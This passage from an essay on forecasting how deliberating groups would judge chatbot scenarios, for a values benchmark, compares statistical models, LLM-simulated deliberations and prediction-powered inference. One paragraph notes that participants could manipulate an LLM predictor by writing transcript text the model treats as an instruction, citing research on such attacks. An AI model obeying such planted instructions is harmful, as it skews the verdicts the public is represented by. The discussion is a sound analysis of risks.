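The simplest method is a statistical model. Its inputs are the first vote on each item and features such as the subject, how familiar it is and who is affected. The organisers fit an equation to 400 deliberated items and check it on another 100. An invented equation might be:

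share in favour after discussion = 5 + 0.9 × share before − 12 if the chatbot passes on information about someone who has not agreed to it

For the chatbot that tells a daughter about her father's missed pills, 90% were in favour at first, so the equation predicts 5 + 81 − 12 = 74%. The equation can only use features that somebody thought to record. *Beyond Polarization* linked opinion change to the support that speakers voiced in discussion, which makes that support a promising feature, but there is none to measure for an item no group has discussed.

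A language model can instead use deliberated items as precedents. For each new item, software finds perhaps ten similar items that groups discussed. The model receives these with their votes before and after discussion and the main reasons people gave, along with the new item and its first vote. It then predicts how people would vote on the new item after discussion. The organisers can repeat this with the precedents in a different order and average the predictions.

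This method can pick up on reasons an equation leaves out, but participants could manipulate it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies attacks in which people try to amplify one viewpoint or suppress another by writing text that a model treats as an instruction. A participant who knew a model would process the transcript could try the same thing.

The most elaborate method simulates the whole discussion. Language-model agents play the participants, each with a profile such as a 62-year-old woman from a particular province. Each agent answers the item privately, receives the briefing, exchanges messages with other agents for several rounds, and answers again. This produces votes from before and after the discussion, plus a transcript.

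The wording of the last step matters. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives each agent the transcript and its earlier answers, then asks it to update its ratings "based on the deliberation". An agent could take this as a request to change at least one rating.

### Simulated Deliberative Polls

The most direct test of a simulated discussion uses a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at first, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used 498 agents, each given a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents received summaries of both sides' arguments and held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

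The researchers ran the simulation with six language models. Support for resuming ended between 31% and 49%, so all six simulations produced a majority for the side that actually lost. They missed the real result by 10 to 29 points, while a forecast that assumed no change from the participants' first answers missed by 2.2 points.

The no-change forecast has an advantage on this poll because opinion hardly moved overall. The agents' discussion was also much more limited than that of the real participants, who questioned experts. But the agents' answers were already inaccurate before the discussion, with initial support ranging from 29% to 89% depending on the model. Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the results closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents kept to the side they were given.

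The discussion also seems to have little effect on the agents. In other simulations, on Korean environmental and family policy, 35% to 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers reran these as monologues in which no agent saw the others' messages, and with five of the six models the groups ended in nearly the same place. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, groups that began unanimous for one side, evenly split or unanimous for the other finished close together on six of seven questions. A benchmark that used such discussions would mostly record the model's own leaning.

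*Before You Poll with LLMs* tests a narrower step, the effect of the briefing, with agents modelled on the voters in America in One Room. The clearest results come from five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters know enough. Real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's agents became 0.50 points more hostile, while those of Gemini, Claude and Llama became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile. Among the models, DeepSeek's agents came closest to the human result, becoming 0.02 points more hostile, but a forecast of no change was closer still.

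Part of the gap may come from the real participants' discussions and expert panels, which the agents did not have. That can't explain why the GPT-5.1 and Gemini agents became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the human shift, when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess.

The paper recommends running a small real poll first and scaling down the shifts of any model that exaggerates. If Gemini's shift is 6.5 times too large, the organisers would divide it by 6.5. However, a scaling factor learned from one kind of question could be badly wrong for another. When the questions named a party, Gemini's agents moved by −0.34 on the opposing party and +0.42 on their own.

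### Predicting individuals

Predicting one person's later opinion is easier to check, because researchers can compare each agent with the person it represents. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's second answer on a five-point scale.

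Given a person's real first answer, the models were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. Predicting that nobody changes their answer would be off by the average distance people moved, so a model is useful only if its error is smaller than that. The pattern of errors is discouraging, because people often kept their first answer, while the models changed it more often and by smaller amounts.

Without the real first answers, all six models failed. Details of age, education and personality made no consistent difference. This suits a benchmark, because the two-stage scheme already collects first answers on every item and organisers need not worry much about detailed profiles. Ravi and colleagues report a more favourable result: GPT-4.1 predicted interviewees' views on two policies with 82% accuracy. But the interviews had asked about those policies, and the researchers checked the predictions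 against people's opinions before the interviews. The model was therefore recovering existing opinions rather than forecasting how they would change.

The most encouraging evidence comes from models trained on real discussions. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has data on 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each person had a four-minute chat with each of the others in their group, and gave their opinions privately before and after the chats. The data cover 107 topics that divide Americans, many of them from the World Values Survey and the Pew survey.

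In simulations of these groups, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.34 points with Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with 0.10 in the real groups. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model further on real participants' messages and opinions, and the fall shrank to 0.06. Here a simulation finally beats the no-change forecast, at least on the average change in spread:

| Test | Real change | Error of the no-change forecast | Error of the models |
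|---|---|---|---|
| Korean reactor poll, share in favour of resuming | +2.2 points | 2.2 | 10.1 to 28.6 |
| America in One Room, hostility to the other party (0–10) | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 to 1.21 |
| DEBATE, spread of opinion within groups, untrained model | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DEBATE, the same after training | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The table compares averages, which a model could match while getting most groups wrong. The DEBATE rows also come from new groups discussing topics the model had seen in training. Chuang and colleagues ran a second test that was closer to a benchmark's problem, training on 75 topics and testing on the other 32. Training again improved the predictions, but gaps remained in how individuals changed their opinions.

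The data were also fairly cheap. Participants earned $10 an hour for sessions of up to half an hour, which came to about $14,000 in total. A benchmark could collect similar data from its own discussions at no extra cost.

### Why success on checkable questions may not carry over

Joaquin Navajas, whose team found that short group discussions improved people's estimates, has since tried the method on language models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat and asked them to agree on an answer. The tasks were to count disks in a jar, judge conference papers, spot sabotage by another AI system and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

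On all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers. For the jar, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. The World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as betting market prices, although the models had no current news.

The gain from talking appeared only when the models differed. In the two tasks where the researchers tried three copies of the same model, the copies did no better after talking. In three of the four tasks, one model working alone beat the group. The best model was Google's for the jar and the football and Anthropic's for the papers, so nobody could have known which to choose without the answers.

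The jar example doesn't justify letting such a group settle value items. A model that corrects a mistake about the jar moves the others towards the truth, but an item like the one about the girl's self-harm has no correct answer. The models may agree on it because they share a leaning, and there is no answer key to reveal that.

Better reasoning would not guarantee a better forecast either. If people hear a strong argument and keep their view, a model that bases its forecast on the argument's strength will predict the wrong verdict.

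The conference papers are a partial exception, because their correct answer was a human decision and discussion brought the models closer to it. However, the reviewers were experts judging quality, and the papers had either been rejected outright or been among the few chosen for a talk. The result justifies testing groups of different models against deliberated verdicts, but it doesn't yet justify trusting those groups.

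### Correcting a score with real verdicts

Even a poor predictor can be of some use if organisers measure its errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. It gives valid confidence intervals whatever the quality of the predictor. For a benchmark:

corrected score = average agreement with predicted verdicts on all items + average of (agreement with the real verdict − agreement with the predicted verdict) on deliberated items

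Suppose a model agrees with 80% of the predicted verdicts on 5,000 items. Groups have discussed a random 500 of these items, and on those the model agrees with the groups' verdicts 6 percentage points less often than with the predicted ones. The corrected score is 80 − 6 = 74%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how much the correction varies between items. If agreement is yes or no, the correction on an item is −1 when the model loses a point, +1 when it gains one and 0 when the prediction was right. If these corrections have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average over 500 items has a variance of 0.4² ÷ 500 = 0.00032. The 80% has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00003, if the items are a sample of the questions the benchmark could have included. Adding the two variances slightly overstates the total. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of 0.019.

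That is barely better than using the 500 real verdicts alone, which would give 74% with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500) = 0.020. If the standard deviation of the corrections were 0.25, the standard error using the predictions would be 0.013.

For yes-or-no verdicts, these standard deviations translate into how often the predictor is right:

| Predictor's accuracy | Standard deviation of corrections | Standard error of the score | Deliberated items that would give the same precision alone |
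|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | | 0.020 | 500 |
| 68% | 0.56 | 0.026 | about 290 |
| 84% | 0.40 | 0.019 | about 550 |
| 89% | 0.33 | 0.016 | about 780 |
| 93% | 0.25 | 0.013 | about 1,200 |

A predictor with 93% accuracy is therefore worth about 700 extra deliberated items, which would take more than 5,000 participant-hours at three groups per item. One with 84% accuracy is worth about 50. The 89% row shows the no-change forecast, assuming it does as well as it did on the forum's nine proposals. Nine proposals are too few to rely on, but the first vote may well predict verdicts better than a language model does, and the organisers already have it.

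In the 68% row, using the predictor is worse than having none. That 68% is close to how often GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which covers about 55,000 comparisons. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual safeguard of multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ. With λ at 1 the method works as above, and with λ at 0 it uses only the real verdicts. The score stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. In the example, the best λ for the 68% predictor is about 0.1, so the predictions hardly count. For the 84% predictor it is about 0.55, which lowers the standard error from 0.019 to 0.017. The planning formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise reduce to the ordinary ones when predictions carry no information.

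The correction fails if the predictor's training data included the verdicts on the 500 items. The predictor would then be more accurate on those items than on the rest, making the correction too small. Organisers who want to train the predictor on deliberated items can split them into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and rotate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this approach and finds that it gives narrower and more stable intervals than the original method. Published verdicts could also end up in a language model's training data, so the organisers should keep them private until they have finished scoring.

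The corrected score still estimates agreement with verdicts from three groups of ten, including their chance errors.

### When the deliberated items were contested ones

The calculation assumes that the organisers chose the 500 items at random. But in the two-stage scheme they chose items on which discussion seemed likely to change the verdict, so the predictor's errors on those items will probably be unusually large.

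Suppose the groups discuss all 500 contested items and a random audit of 415 of the other 4,500. Replacing predicted verdicts with real ones lowers the model's agreement by 24 points on the contested items and by 4 on the audited ones. A plain average over the 915 items would cut the score by about 15 points, from 80% to 65%, but this overstates the drop because contested items make up more than half of the deliberated items and only a tenth of the benchmark.

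To fix this, the organisers weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection. Every contested item was certain to be chosen and has a weight of 1. An audited item had a chance of 415 in 4,500, so it has a weight of 10.8 and stands for nearly eleven items like it. The average correction becomes:

(500 × −24 + 4,500 × −4) ÷ 5,000 = −6 points

The score is again 74%. Without an audit, the settled items would have had no chance of selection, so no weighting could represent them. A small audit would leave the score imprecise. If corrections on settled items have a standard deviation of 0.3, auditing 415 items leaves a standard error of about 1.3 points in the final score. Auditing 59 items is enough to detect reversals but leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points.

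The weights are simple only if the organisers settle the chances of selection in advance. They may prefer to look at the first month's results and then send groups more items of the kind that reversed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this research assumes selection does not depend on earlier answers, though newer extensions allow it to. Organisers who change their selection midway should use one of these extensions, or at least record each item's chance of selection when they draw it.

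### A good total and unknown labels

If the predictor is wrong on 16% of the deliberated items, it is probably wrong on more than 700 of the 4,500 undiscussed ones. Nobody knows which ones, and the corrected score of 74% doesn't help identify them.

This may not matter for ranking models, but it matters for almost every other use of a benchmark. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts would train it on the incorrect ones too. A researcher who lists the scenarios a model got wrong would include some that it got right. A journalist who reports that the public wants chatbots to tell parents about self-harm could be citing a predicted verdict on a question no group discussed.

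Scores for individual subjects are less precise than the overall score. If the 500 random items cover 20 subjects equally, each subject has 25 items, and corrections with a standard deviation of 0.4 give its score a standard error of about eight points. The organisers could publish the overall score but would need more groups before saying that a model does worse on privacy than on medicine.

### Using models to set the standard for models

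If a model predicts people's verdicts, the benchmark partly checks whether models agree with that model, and its relatives will have an advantage.

For example, two models might each agree with 74% of real verdicts. Model A comes from the same developer as the predictor and shares many of its mistakes, so it agrees with 84% of the predicted verdicts. Model B agrees with 72%. The benchmark would show Model A 12 points ahead, even though both models agree with real verdicts equally often.

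Prediction-powered inference resolves this objection for total scores. The organisers compute a separate correction for each model on the same deliberated items, and here it would be about −10 points for model A and +2 for model B. A biased predictor makes the scores less precise but does not favour any model, because the human verdicts determine the result. Scoring more models requires no extra discussion. Single verdicts have no such correction, so the objection still applies to them.

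Another reply is to average predictors from several developers, so that their biases cancel. The Korean simulations are evidence against relying on that, because the six models came from four developers in two countries and all six ended on the wrong side. Organisers could also replace the language models with a statistical model based on people's first votes. That removes most of the circularity, unless a language model wrote the agendas for the deliberated items or coded the features.

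A deeper form of the objection is that a deliberated verdict has authority because people weighed the reasons, and even an accurate forecast lacks that authority. Someone who disagrees with the verdict on the girl's self-harm can be told what thirty people heard and why they decided as they did, but a predicted verdict is only a number. The best response is to store deliberated and predicted verdicts separately and use the predictions only inside a corrected total.

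Simulated discussions can also help even when they don't predict verdicts. Rountree and Gastil, in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, argue that simulations should "support rather than replace human judgment", for example by training facilitators. In the Korean study, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Organisers could run such debates on the 4,500 settled items and look for arguments the first voters hadn't considered. If they found one about the man with the pills, they could send the item to real groups. The Korean researchers had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the agents'. Organisers would therefore first need to check, on items that groups had already discussed, whether simulated debates produce the arguments that changed people's minds.
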